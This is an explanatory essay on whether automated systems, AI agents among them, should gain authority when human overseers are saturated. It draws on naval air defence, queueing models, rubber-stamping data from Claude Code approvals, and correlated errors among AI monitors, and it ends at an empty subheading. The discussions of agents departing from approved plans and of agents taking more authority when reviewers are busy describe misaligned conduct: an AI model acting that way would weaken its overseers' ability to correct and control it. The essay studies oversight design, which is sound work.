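# When an AI system should take more authority because its human overseers are saturated

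## What it means to hand over authority under overload

In many automated systems, the machine proposes an action and a person approves it, or the machine acts while a person watches and can step in. Both arrangements need people who have time to decide. Some systems have a rule that lets the machine do more on its own when people run out of time. Designers have written such rules, or similar ones, for warships, power grids, stock exchanges and, most recently, AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks through actions such as running commands and editing files.

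Naval air defence illustrates the difficulty. Between 10 and 20 sailors stand watch in a US warship's combat information center, the room from which the ship fights (Ziezulewicz, 2025, *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*). When radar picks up a ballistic missile coming out of Yemen, they have to confirm that it is inbound, that the ship's weapons can reach it, and that nobody is on deck. Cmdr. Jeremy Robertson, who commanded the destroyer USS Carney in the Red Sea in 2023 and 2024, said the whole sequence took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). A crew that handled missiles one at a time would get through three to six a minute. If ten arrive in the same minute, some will reach the ship before anyone has assessed them.

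Drones make it worse because they behave like aircraft on radar. A former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz that the watch locks onto an unknown object, identifies it, and then checks again in case the radar or a sailor has swapped it with a nearby one. The commander said this is hard with a couple of aircraft and "very, very hard" with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones. Sailors who routinely clear false radar returns off the screen can clear a real missile by mistake, and crews can also mistake friendly aircraft for threats. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 during a sustained drone and missile attack.

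Navy crews still face overload. The destroyer USS Spruance shot down twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles on its 2026 deployment to the Middle East, according to *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026). *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home* (Hlad, 2026) reports that the USS Frank E. Petersen Jr., from the same strike group, came home after 40 days of combat.

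The sailors in that room are *overseers*: people whose approval, veto or supervision the machine's actions depend on. The machine's *authority* is what it may do without their prior consent. *Saturation* is the state in which decisions arrive faster than the overseers can make them with care. A crew that keeps up only by accepting whatever the screen proposes is still saturated. Saturation depends on the crew's fatigue and training as well as on the attack, so ten tracks that a fresh watch could manage may overwhelm the same watch at the end of a long night. A *trigger* is a condition that, when met, changes the machine's authority.

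Authority differs from responsibility, which concerns who answers for the outcome. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, point out that the agent who performs a task is often not the one responsible for it, especially where people and machines share the work. This split creates new work, because somebody has to monitor the machine, communicate with it and coordinate with it. This work offsets part of the relief that a handover is supposed to give an overseer.

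### Four levels of authority

*Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* (De Greef and Arciszewski, 2009) presents a four-level scale of automation from Dutch naval research that shows clearly where authority changes hands. A *track* is the ship's record of one outside object, such as an aircraft or a boat. Somebody has to classify each track by type, identify it as friendly, neutral or hostile, judge the threat and perhaps engage it. The machine continuously works out its own answers for every track and stores them separately from the crew's. The levels differ in what happens to the machine's answers.

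| Level | What the machine does | What happens if the overseer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| ADVICE | Shows its answer when the overseer asks for it | The machine's answer has no effect |
| CONSENT | Compares its answer with the overseer's and flags any difference | The overseer's answer stands |
| VETO | Acts on its own answer and alerts the overseer | The machine's action goes ahead |
| SYSTEM | Acts on its own answer without an alert | The machine's action goes ahead |

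CONSENT is a warning that the person's and the system's pictures of the world no longer match, often because new information has arrived and the person's picture is out of date. The name is a little misleading, since nobody consents to anything at that level.

An overseer who is too busy to respond holds the machine back at CONSENT and below, but lets it proceed at VETO and above. VETO and SYSTEM give the machine the same authority, and de Greef and Arciszewski describe its responsibility as equal at both. The only difference is that VETO alerts the overseer, and a saturated overseer has little time to read the alert. If an officer is still working on the third missile, an alert about the seventh will not stop the machine from firing at it. A designer who responds to overload by moving from prior approval to a veto should treat the change as close to full autonomy for as long as the overload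 lasts.

TNO, the Dutch research organisation behind the four-level scheme, has since produced a finer one for uncrewed naval boats. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) uses eight levels adapted from NASA and lets the level vary between the stages of a single decision. For example, the machine might gather and interpret sensor data largely by itself while a person still chooses the action. The researchers mixed levels after two naval experts tried two single-level designs and preferred each in different situations. Two more experts then assessed the mixed version. Four experts are thin support, and the paper describes the detailed pattern for carrying out actions as a concept.

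van Tuijn and colleagues describe human-approved execution, in which a safety-critical action waits for explicit approval "or the expiry of a visible time-to-veto interval". But an expired timer shows only that nobody objected in time, and it will run out more often when overseers are busier. In effect, the timer hands authority to the system under overload, even though the mode is labelled human-approved. Planners can lock critical tasks to this mode for a whole mission, but the system can still gain authority this way as long as the mode includes the timer.

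In the four-level scheme, a level of automation applies to one task on one track rather than to the whole ship, so the machine could identify distant airliners by itself while the crew keeps every decision to fire. Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft (2009), in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, add "working agreements", in which users set the lowest and highest levels of automation in advance so that the machine cannot take on responsibility they did not mean to give it.

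### Load triggers, event triggers and standing delegation

"Letting the machine take over when humans can't keep up" covers at least three arrangements that need different justifications, though people often speak of it as one.

A *load trigger* depends on the overseers' measured or estimated workload. De Greef and Arciszewski call this global aiding. When the crew falls behind, the machine takes over the work that the crew can give up with the least harm to their understanding of the situation, and it returns that work when things are quiet. Feigh and colleagues describe a non-naval example, the Communications Scheduler, which detects when a soldier's workload is high and takes over sorting incoming messages so that the soldier can retrieve them when there is time.

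An *event trigger* depends on events in the outside world. For example, the machine acts when a hostile missile comes within a set distance and the crew has not engaged it. De Greef and Arciszewski call this local aiding and regard it as a safety net. The crew need not be overloaded. It may be distracted, fixed on something else, or putting off a decision with serious consequences. In an earlier paper, from 2007, they note that such triggers are insensitive to the resources the operator has available. A trigger based only on range would activate even when an attentive crew had nothing else to do, and would fail to activate when a crew was overwhelmed by tracks that were all still outside the set distance.

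Under *standing delegation*, the machine holds the authority all the time, with no trigger. The uncrewed boats in van Tuijn and colleagues' design, for example, may manoeuvre to keep clear of one another and tell the operator afterwards. Few people would object to that. Standing delegation becomes contentious when past overload is the reason for it. Suppose a team cannot keep up with approval requests during one bad month and gives the machine permanent permission. The machine keeps that permission in the quiet months that follow, when people could have made the decisions.

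Justifying a load trigger requires evidence that its measurement tracks saturation. An event trigger requires evidence that people could not respond in the time between the event and the harm. Standing delegation requires the most evidence, because the machine must be shown to decide well enough at all times, including when a careful person is free to decide. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the other two.

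In *adaptive* automation the machine changes its own level of automation, and in *adaptable* automation a person does. Adaptable automation keeps people in control of how much the machine may do, but De Greef and Arciszewski argue that an overloaded operator would very likely neglect the extra task of switching levels. A colleague or supervisor could switch levels instead, but De Greef and Arciszewski expect that person to need independent measurements of the operator's workload, so this option doesn't avoid the problem of measuring it. Working agreements are a sensible compromise because people choose the range of levels beforehand, while they have time to think, and the machine changes its level only within that range.

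### Rouse's adaptive aiding

The idea of tying a machine's help to the state of the person goes back to W. B. Rouse, who introduced *adaptive aiding* in 1988. De Greef and Arciszewski quote the definition, in which the machine helps "only at those points in time when human performance needs support". This help comes and goes, unlike the older practice in which engineers fixed the division of work between person and machine at the design stage.

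Drawing on later work by Endsley and Kiris (1995), de Greef and Arciszewski say the aim is to keep a person's workload within a proper range, neither too high nor too low. People with too little to do let their attention slip and lose track of the situation, which de Greef and Arciszewski hold can be as disastrous as overload. Adaptive automation must therefore return work to people when things calm down, even if the machine could carry on without them. This weakens the case for using overload to justify standing delegation, because the theory that supports giving the machine more authority during an attack also supports taking it back afterwards. An overseer who has watched the machine do everything for weeks is also poorly placed to take charge when it fails.

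The evidence that adaptive aiding works is encouraging, but it comes mainly from laboratories and simulators. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (2010) reported a 60% efficiency effect with eight naval officers in a realistic command environment. In 2009, Arciszewski and colleagues found no examples in the literature of adaptive automation in real operational settings. In 2012, Feigh and colleagues still described most adaptive systems as experimental, which they attributed partly to the difficulty of telling what state the user is in. A system that gets the user's state wrong can help at the wrong moment and make things worse.

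### Where machines already act without asking

On warships, the combat system's automatic mode may fire at tracks that fit criteria the crew entered beforehand, such as speed, heading and range. The mode is adaptable automation because the crew switches it on, but after that each shot depends on what a track does.

In power grids, protective relays may disconnect a line, a generator or a block of customers. An electrical measurement triggers them, such as the grid's frequency falling below a fixed threshold.

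Stock exchanges have automatic rules that may suspend trading in one share or across the whole market when prices move beyond a fixed limit.

In some set-ups, AI agents are allowed to run commands or change files without a person's approval once an automated check has passed the action. Often no particular event triggers this. A user turns the mode on and leaves it on, because people who face a long run of approval requests tend to grant nearly all of them. This is a standing delegation that began as a response to overload but continues whether or not the user is still overloaded.

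Relays and trading halts respond to events, regardless of human workload, on the assumption that no person could respond in time. They would act the same way if the control room had twice the staff. Saturation is a different problem, and one way to identify it is to ask whether more people would help. If more reviewers would clear the queue, the problem is saturation, and hiring might solve it. More reviewers would not help with a fault that spreads before anyone can read the alarm. The destroyer has both problems, because a larger watch could assess more tracks in parallel but would still have only nine to 20 seconds to respond to each missile. The good record of relays therefore does little to support the argument that an AI agent should gain authority whenever its reviewers are busy. Trading halts support it even less, because they only stop trading, which gives people time to decide.

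Anyone who has to design or judge a rule of this sort faces a series of questions, and the answer to each one shapes the next:

1. Are the overseers saturated, and what measurement would show it?
2. If they are, should the machine take over, or should it fall back on a *safe default*, an action such as waiting or stopping that does little harm if nobody decides?
3. If it takes over, which condition should trigger the transfer?
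4. What may the machine do once it has the authority, and who fixes those limits, thresholds and delays in advance? Navies, grid operators, exchanges and the developers of AI agents have given very different answers.
5. How does authority return to people who may have lost track of events in the meantime?
6. Could someone cause the overload on purpose, or gain from letting it build up?
7. How can an auditor find out whether the trigger works, both before anyone relies on it and after?

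## Measuring whether the overseers are saturated

Saturation takes two forms. In a *backlog*, requests pile up and decisions come late. In *rubber-stamping*, decisions come on time only because people have stopped thinking about them. A backlog is easy to notice because work stalls and somebody complains. Rubber-stamping keeps the queue short, so a manager who watches only the queue will think that oversight is going well.

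### Late decisions

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, offers a simple model of a backlog. One reviewer handles every request in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random, at an average rate of λ an hour. Review times are random too (many short, a few long) and average 75 seconds, so a reviewer who always has something to do completes μ = 48 an hour. Textbooks call this an M/M/1 queue. As long as λ stays below μ, three formulas describe its long-run behaviour:

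- The share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up is ρ = λ/μ.
- The mean time from request to decision, including the review itself, is W = 1/(μ − λ).
- The chance that a decision takes longer than a time t is e^(−(μ − λ)t).

At 40 requests an hour, for example, W is 1/(48 − 40) of an hour, or 7.5 minutes. Ten minutes is a sixth of an hour, so the chance of exceeding it is e^(−8/6), or about 26%.

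| Requests an hour | Reviewer's time occupied | Mean time to decision | Chance of more than 10 minutes | Mean number of undecided requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50% | 2.5 minutes | 2% | 1 |
| 40 | 83% | 7.5 minutes | 26% | 5 |
| 46 | 96% | 30 minutes | 72% | 23 |

Going from 40 to 46 requests an hour adds 15% to the work and quadruples the delay, because spare capacity, μ − λ, falls from eight reviews an hour to two. Requests arrive at random and sometimes bunch up, and the reviewer needs spare capacity to clear the backlog. Ten extra requests take about 25 minutes to clear at 24 arrivals an hour and about five hours at 46. Idle time earlier in the day doesn't help, because nobody can review a request before it arrives. At 47 an hour the mean delay is an hour. At 48 or more the queue keeps growing, so the delay has no long-run average.

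Average delay is therefore a poor early warning, because it stays tolerable until the reviewer is nearly fully occupied and then climbs steeply. The share of time the reviewer is occupied gives more notice. A common rule of thumb puts the limit for people at 70 to 80%, where the mean delay in this model is about four to six minutes. In the same model, adding a second reviewer to a shared queue of 46 requests an hour cuts the mean time to decision from 30 minutes to about 1.6.

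Real queues differ from this one in ways that mostly make things worse. The biggest omission is probably bursts. If 60 requests arrive in one hour, the reviewer ends that hour about 12 behind. If the rate then drops to 40, the backlog shrinks by only eight an hour and takes another hour and a half to clear. A daily average would hide this backlog. Agents are likely to produce bursts, since one broken server can make twenty of them ask for help at once.

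The model also leaves out priorities. Reviewers can take urgent requests first, but that doesn't add capacity, so the other requests wait longer. The model leaves out fatigue too. At 46 requests an hour, slowing from 75 seconds per review to 78 would raise the long-run mean delay from 30 minutes to six and a half hours. Reviewers wouldn't see that average in practice, because the backlog would take far longer than a shift to build up. Even the 30-minute average takes more than a working day to develop from an empty queue. The formulas are better for estimating the workload at which delays become a problem than for predicting the delay on a given afternoon.

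### Prompt decisions without thought

A reviewer can make a backlog disappear by reading less. Suppose a reviewer who faces 46 requests an hour cuts the average review from 75 seconds to 30. Capacity rises to 120 an hour, and the mean time to decision falls from 30 minutes to 49 seconds. The queue would look the same if the reviewer had become better at the job. To tell the two apart, we need some sign of how well the reviewer is deciding, and all the available signs have weaknesses.

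The *approval rate*, the share of requests that reviewers accept, is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user by default before it ran a command or changed a file, though automated checks are now the default on several of Anthropic's subscription plans. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and a later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, gives 97%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that review can become habitual, while granting that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. That interpretation also supports the case Anthropic was making for automated checks. The rate would also be 97% if users read everything carefully and 3% of requests deserved refusal. The rate may have risen from 93% because users grew less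 careful or because Claude made fewer bad requests.

When harmful requests are rare, the approval rate barely depends on whether a reviewer catches them. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and two reviewers treat harmless requests alike, their approval rates will differ by only 0.1 percentage points even if one catches all harmful requests and the other catches none.

Comparing how often users reject different kinds of request helps a little. *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of single permission requests. This shows that users can refuse, but the gap doesn't prove that they neglect the commands, because people can disagree with a plan on grounds of taste or priority, while few have views about a command that lists files.

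*Review time* can show that someone approved a request without reading it, but not that they reviewed it carefully. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word change takes two minutes to read, so someone who approved it after five seconds did not read it. Someone who took ten minutes may have studied it closely or stepped away. Two seconds is enough to review a command that lists files, so review times mean little unless an analyst compares them with the length and difficulty of each request.

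*Planted test cases* are harmless imitations of dangerous requests. The catch rate on them comes closest to measuring whether overseers stop what they should. 华尔街见闻 reports that in Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers stopped a planted command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 prompts.

Catch rates take a long time to estimate. If one request in 100 is a plant, a reviewer who handles 320 requests a day sees about three. After three days, that reviewer might have caught eight plants out of ten, which is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. This is too slow for a trigger that has to detect saturation the same afternoon. Using more plants would speed up the estimate, but it would add to the reviewer's work and lead the reviewer to expect them. Plants also test only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

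*Self-rated workload* is people's own score of how hard they are working. Asking for it interrupts the work, and reviewers have a reason to misreport it if they know that a high score brings extra help or a reprimand. *Physiological measures* such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity don't require anyone to answer questions, but they are also affected by heat, caffeine, bright light and fear.

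It may be possible to measure overseers' workload without sensors. Rusnock (2013), in *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling And Evaluation Of Adaptive Automation*, simulated an operator who interprets intelligence from several uncrewed vehicles and reports threats, and estimated workload from the tasks themselves. The estimates correlated highly with established self-rating scales and predicted workload better than many physiological measures did. This is a decent argument for estimating load from incoming work, as a naval workload model also does. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because an estimate can match how hard people feel they are working without matching how many mistakes they make.

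Self-ratings and physiological measures can also miss reviewers who are rubber-stamping, because rubber-stamping takes little effort. A reviewer who stopped reading an hour ago may feel fine and have a slow pulse, and a system that measured only strain would register them as having spare capacity. Strain is a sign of people who are still trying to keep up, so review times and catch rates are more useful for detecting those who have given up. A sensible arrangement is to track occupied time and review time continuously, and to use planted cases over weeks to check whether the short reviews are the careless ones.

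### "Oversight saturation"

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a Gradient Institute report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes how people who oversee AI agents come to rubber-stamp the agents' work, a problem it calls "oversight saturation". It begins when agents produce more activity than people can review, and the activity compounds as the number of agents grows. Reviewers come to over-trust the agents' output and stop maintaining their own understanding of the task, a tendency known as automation bias. Repeated requests wear them down until they approve by reflex. They may then disengage altogether, and over time they can lose the skills they need to judge the work.

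Reid and colleagues stress that this can go on unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through. A clean safety record is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are coping, because the agents may just not have proposed anything terrible yet.

Their main preventive measure is an attention budget, which sets the maximum load each reviewer can sustain over a given period at each level of risk. The organisation tracks the age of the queue, approvals per hour, review time, the catch rate on planted errors, and how often reviewers escalate or override. When the load exceeds the budget, the system must slow the agents down, pause the low-priority ones or bring in more reviewers.

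Those responses do not include giving the agents more authority. Reid and colleagues do let automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions, but they justify this by the actions' low stakes, so it applies however busy the overseers are. This is a standing delegation, and a fairly uncontroversial one.

The account relies on earlier research about people and automation, and each organisation has to find its own maximum, the load at which its reviewers start to miss things. The queue formulas can't supply that number because they only show when decisions become late. Reid and colleagues suggest one way to find it, which is to establish the right answer for past cases with ample time and resources, then compare it with what reviewers catch under a normal workload.

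### Attention inside Anthropic

Anthropic, which uses agents for almost everything, has published figures on the demand for its employees' attention. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. They call human attention the bottleneck for what agents can produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

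That 80% doesn't necessarily mean the overseers are severely saturated. In the queue model at 24 requests an hour, the reviewer is idle half the time and requests get a decision in 2.5 minutes on average. An agent that worked for 40 seconds between questions would still spend about 80% of its time waiting for that reviewer. Agents can also wait while people eat lunch or sit in meetings. An idle agent may waste money, but it does no harm while it waits. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

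The reading-time estimates are more telling. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Hochstein gives the breakdown by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
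| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has 168 hours, so the engineers can't be reading it all, and an oversight policy that relied on them to do so would not work. It is harder to say whether they are missing anything important. Much of what an agent writes is intermediate working that nobody needs to see. But the estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, and checking code properly is slower than reading prose.

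Anthropic's staff deleted or reverted agent-written code no more often than human-written code, according to a Korean summary of the study, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). People usually revert code after they notice something wrong with it, and saturated reviewers notice less, so equal rates could mean either that the agents' code is as good as the humans' code or that it is somewhat worse and nobody has looked.

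The agents have also created new work for employees, who devoted 22% of their interactive sessions to managing agents, up from 10%, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Some of this work is building tools to protect attention, such as an agent that sorts other agents' requests. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared the agents to children, one of whom asks for a juice box to be opened as urgently as another asks for help with a cut finger.

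### Overload or bad design

The engineer's complaint is about how agents ask for approval, and fewer requests alone would not fix it. People can approve carelessly because they have too much to decide, because most of the prompts are trivial, or because the prompts leave out information they need. Giving the AI system more authority relieves the overload, but if the problem is badly designed prompts, it removes the reviewer without fixing the prompts.

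The simplest check is whether careless approval rises and falls with the reviewers' load. If reviewers catch most planted cases in quiet hours and miss them in busy ones, they are overloaded, and a trigger based on load would at least respond to the right problem. If they miss them at all hours, something other than load is the cause. Anthropic's testers let through about 83% of the planted commands even early in a session, so their decline later in the session accounts for only a small part of their failures. They may have already been in the habit of approving, not understood the commands, or not cared much about a project that wasn't theirs.

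Giving the same reviewers the same requests with plenty of time shows whether their mistakes come from overload or missing information. If they still get the requests wrong, they lack either the expertise or the facts. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents often don't give reviewers the facts they need. An agent's reasoning, plans and tool calls are long, spread over many components and liable to change or disappear, so a user may be unable to find out even why the agent chose a certain tool. This problem doesn't depend on how busy reviewers are, and a second reviewer would lack the same information. Their position paper draws on a broad literature about automation as well as the still-limited evidence about agents.

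To check for trivial prompts, an unhurried expert can review a sample of approved requests and count how many could conceivably have deserved refusal. If almost none could, the system is asking for approval too often. In the queue model, dropping ten of the 46 hourly requests would cut the mean delay from 30 minutes to about 18 if each of the ten took 15 seconds to review. The delay would fall to five minutes if they took as long as the rest, but trivial prompts are usually quicker. The bigger benefit is probably to attention, because reviewers who see fewer pointless prompts are less likely to approve requests out of habit.

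Letting an agent list files without asking gives it some authority, but only over an action that never needed a decision, and the permission doesn't depend on how busy the reviewer is. Other remedies don't extend its authority even that far. A system can group related requests into one or clearly mark the dangerous ones. Developers can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks dangerous actions, though Anthropic warns that each new capability then needs its own configuration.

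Users reject plans much more often than individual steps, which is a reason to ask them to approve a whole plan instead of every step. However, an agent can depart from its plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would go on to do. Dangerous steps therefore need their own prompt. Designers also shouldn't automate every decision that a machine could make, since Reid and colleagues recommend keeping some for people so that they stay engaged and in practice.

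A team may solve the problem by fixing its prompts and giving reviewers the information they need. If reviewers still decide well only when they have enough time, they are overloaded.

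## Deciding whether the machine should take over, wait or stop

Saturation is evidence that people are deciding badly, but not that the machine decides well. The machine's record from quiet weeks may not predict how it performs during saturation, because whatever overloads the people can also make the machine's task harder. An attack large enough to overwhelm a ship's crew may include decoys and tactics that nobody has seen before. A sudden burst of requests from AI agents may come from a fault that the developers of the automated check never tested for.

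ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper that urges the US Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, argues that autonomy in weapons is most useful when decisions must be fast or communications are down. It argues that these are also the conditions in which current AI models are most fragile, operators are most inclined to trust them, and nobody can step in.

A hundred ordinary airliners can overwhelm a radar operator without confusing a machine that has classified thousands like them. The case for a handover is strongest when people face too many familiar cases, and weakest when the cases are unfamiliar or someone designed them to deceive. Measuring people's workload doesn't show which of these situations they are in.

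### Comparing four responses

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a simple criterion for choosing between a person and a machine, which is to use whichever has the better expected result. The calculation takes estimates of how often each one misses a real failure and how often it raises a false alarm, and weights them by how serious the errors are and how common failures are.

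A saturated team has at least four options. It can leave the decisions to tired people, let the machine decide, hold everything until people recover, or cut the load through triage, extra staff or slower intake. Comparing them requires terms for delay and for extra help:

Expected loss = (harmful requests × miss rate × cost of a miss) + (harmless requests × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm) + cost of delay + cost of extra help

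Suppose 1,000 requests arrive in one afternoon when the reviewers are overloaded, and ten are harmful. Missing a harmful request costs $10,000 and a false alarm costs $50. Holding everything overnight costs $20 a request, and calling in extra reviewers costs $5,000. These figures, like the error rates below, are invented.

| Response | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Delay or staff | Expected loss |
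|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tired people decide | 60% | 2% | $60,000 | $990 | $0 | $60,990 |
| Machine decides | 15% | 5% | $15,000 | $2,475 | $0 | $17,475 |
| Hold overnight | 20% | 2% | $20,000 | $990 | $20,000 | $40,990 |
| Call in reviewers | 20% | 2% | $20,000 | $990 | $5,000 | $25,990 |

Letting the machine decide has the lowest expected loss by a comfortable margin. But suppose its 15% miss rate comes from ordinary traffic, and it misses 40% of this afternoon's unfamiliar requests. Its expected loss then rises to $42,475, and calling in reviewers becomes the best response. Even holding everything overnight costs slightly less than using the machine. The machine stops being the best choice once its miss rate passes about 23.5%.

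At 40%, the machine still does better than the tired people, so a designer who compared only those two would hand over authority and lose about $16,000 more than by calling in reviewers. Most arguments for a handover under overload rely on this two-way comparison.

The best response also depends on the other numbers. With the machine at 40%, cutting the cost of delay from $20 to $4 a request would make holding the cheapest response. But the example is optimistic about how well rested people perform. If they missed 83% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's paid testers did early in their sessions, neither rest nor extra staff would help much, and letting the machine take over would be cheapest even at 40%.

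The machine's miss rate under overload is probably the hardest figure to obtain. A designer can test the machine on past bursts, but these won't include methods that attackers haven't used yet.

### When errors coincide

The formula also assumes that ten misses do ten times as much harm as one, which hides a difference between people and machines. Suppose 100 teams each face one harmful action a day, and each team has its own reviewer, who independently misses 10% of them. About ten harmful actions get through on an average day, and more than 20 get through on fewer than one day in a thousand.

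Now suppose a single automated check guards all 100 teams. It also misses 10%, but its misses coincide. On nine days out of ten it stops everything, and on the tenth a trick it can't recognise gets through to all 100. The average is still ten misses a day. An organisation that can repair ten broken systems at once but not 100 is much worse off with the automated check.

Real reviewers aren't fully independent, since they share training and procedures, and one surge can tire them all. The gap is therefore smaller than in the example, but there are good reasons to expect machines' errors to coincide more than people's. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's highly automated Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, according to CNAS (2017), an American defence think tank. An article in Small Wars Journal contrasts the Tornado case, a failure in one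 battery's identification system, with a fault in an AI model, which would recur in every unit that runs the same model. The F-18 shoot-down suggests that the 2003 problem may also have extended beyond one battery.

One remedy is to have a second AI model check the first. If each missed 10% of problems independently, both would miss only 1%, but if they had the same blind spots, both would still miss 10%. Language models fall somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and found more agreement between accurate models and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar errors. This is a problem for oversight because people tend to rely on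 AI checks more as the remaining mistakes get harder to spot.

Using models from different families helps only partly. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which covers 15 open-weight models from five families, found that diversity lowered the correlation between errors but did not remove the blind spot. The researchers also tried probes, which read a model's internal state instead of its written answer. Probes cut the share of false claims on which models wrongly agreed from 13.3% to 9.1% because they were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

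### Whether the machine can wait

Exact figures for expected loss are often unavailable, but three questions give a rougher guide. Is there a safe default? How soon will harm occur if nobody acts? Can anyone undo the action?

| Case | Safe default | Time until harm if nobody acts | Can people undo the action? | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | None, because waiting lets the missile hit | Seconds | No | The machine fires, within limits that people set beforehand |
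| Grid relays | Partial: disconnecting protects equipment but cuts off customers | Fractions of a second to minutes | Usually, by reconnecting | The machine disconnects |
| Stock markets | Pausing trading | Seconds to minutes | A pause, yes; completed trades, seldom | The machine pauses trading and people decide what follows |
| AI agents | Usually waiting | Often no harm beyond the delay | An edited file, usually; a sent email, no | The agent waits before irreversible actions |

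Missile defence is the hardest case because a mistaken shot and a failure to fire are both irreversible. A crew can't recall an interceptor that is about to hit a friendly aircraft or undo a missile strike on its own ship. A navy may reasonably accept the risk of a wrong shot because holding fire could be just as deadly.

An AI agent about to delete a database, by contrast, can wait, because the database can still be deleted later. The naval argument therefore doesn't apply to agents merely because their reviewers are overloaded. It does apply to some agents, however. One that defends a network during a cyberattack may have no safe default, and one that stops halfway through a data migration may leave things worse than if it had finished.

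Defenders of automated checks reasonably reply that stopping disrupts people's work, and people react to the disruption. A user who returns after lunch to find an agent stuck on a trivial question may switch off the checks altogether. If strict human review misses 20% of harmful actions and 30% of users disable it, the overall miss rate is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 100%, or 44%. If an automated check misses 35% but only 2% of users disable it, the overall rate is about 36%, which is lower because more users leave the check on.

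This is a strong argument for automated checks where users can turn prompts off, but a weaker one inside a company that can lock the setting. It also supports a standing delegation, since users find pointless prompts annoying on quiet days too. It does not support giving an agent more authority when its reviewers fall behind.

### Who should decide in an emergency

Sometimes a safe default is available only for a limited time. When an engine fails during an aircraft's take-off run, the rule is for the pilot to stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and to continue the take-off if it has reached V1. Inagaki (2003) explains in *Adaptive Automation* that the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin to slow the aircraft.

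Inagaki had published a probability model of this decision in 2000. The sensor can raise a false alert. The pilot can misread the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike may produce similar symptoms, or can hesitate over whether the alert is real. Wrong and late decisions have costs that vary with the circumstances. Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alert and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority:

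- Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
- Almost at V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed.
- Between those speeds, the answer depends on the situation.

Hesitation does little harm at low speed, but near V1 it uses up the time left to stop. The model makes authority depend on how much time remains, which is closer to an event trigger than to a load trigger.

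Inagaki also considered whether a better display could let the pilot keep authority throughout. An "Engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. The proposed display would show "Go" or "Abort" instead. In experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, improving the display alone did not make decisions as accurate as trading authority between pilot and computer did.

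Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, apply similar reasoning to cars. The car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. The computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes. In their model, the chance of preventing an accident is:

- with automatic braking, P(computer recognises the danger) × P(computer notices that the driver isn't braking)
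- with a warning, the same product × P(driver responds to the warning)

If the first two probabilities were 95% and 99%, and drivers responded in time to 70% of warnings, braking would prevent 94% of accidents and a warning would prevent 66%. Braking can never do worse on this measure, because the warning adds a step that can fail.

Automatic braking has a drawback when the computer detects danger on a safe road. A computer that only warns the driver makes this mistake equally often, but an unneeded warning is an annoyance, while unneeded braking may cause a rear-end crash. The computer could wait for more information before deciding whether there is danger, but a later warning would leave the driver less time to react. Time pressure therefore strengthens the case for letting the machine act, provided it rarely mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one. That condition may not hold in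 novel or deceptive circumstances.

Inagaki and Sheridan also describe driving-simulator experiments in which drivers accepted automatic braking but were reluctant to accept a system that blocked an unsafe lane change. They conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. They suggest a softer version that makes the steering wheel harder to turn but still lets a determined driver change lanes. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so the experiments can't show how drivers would respond to one that sometimes did.

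### Deferring to people who tire

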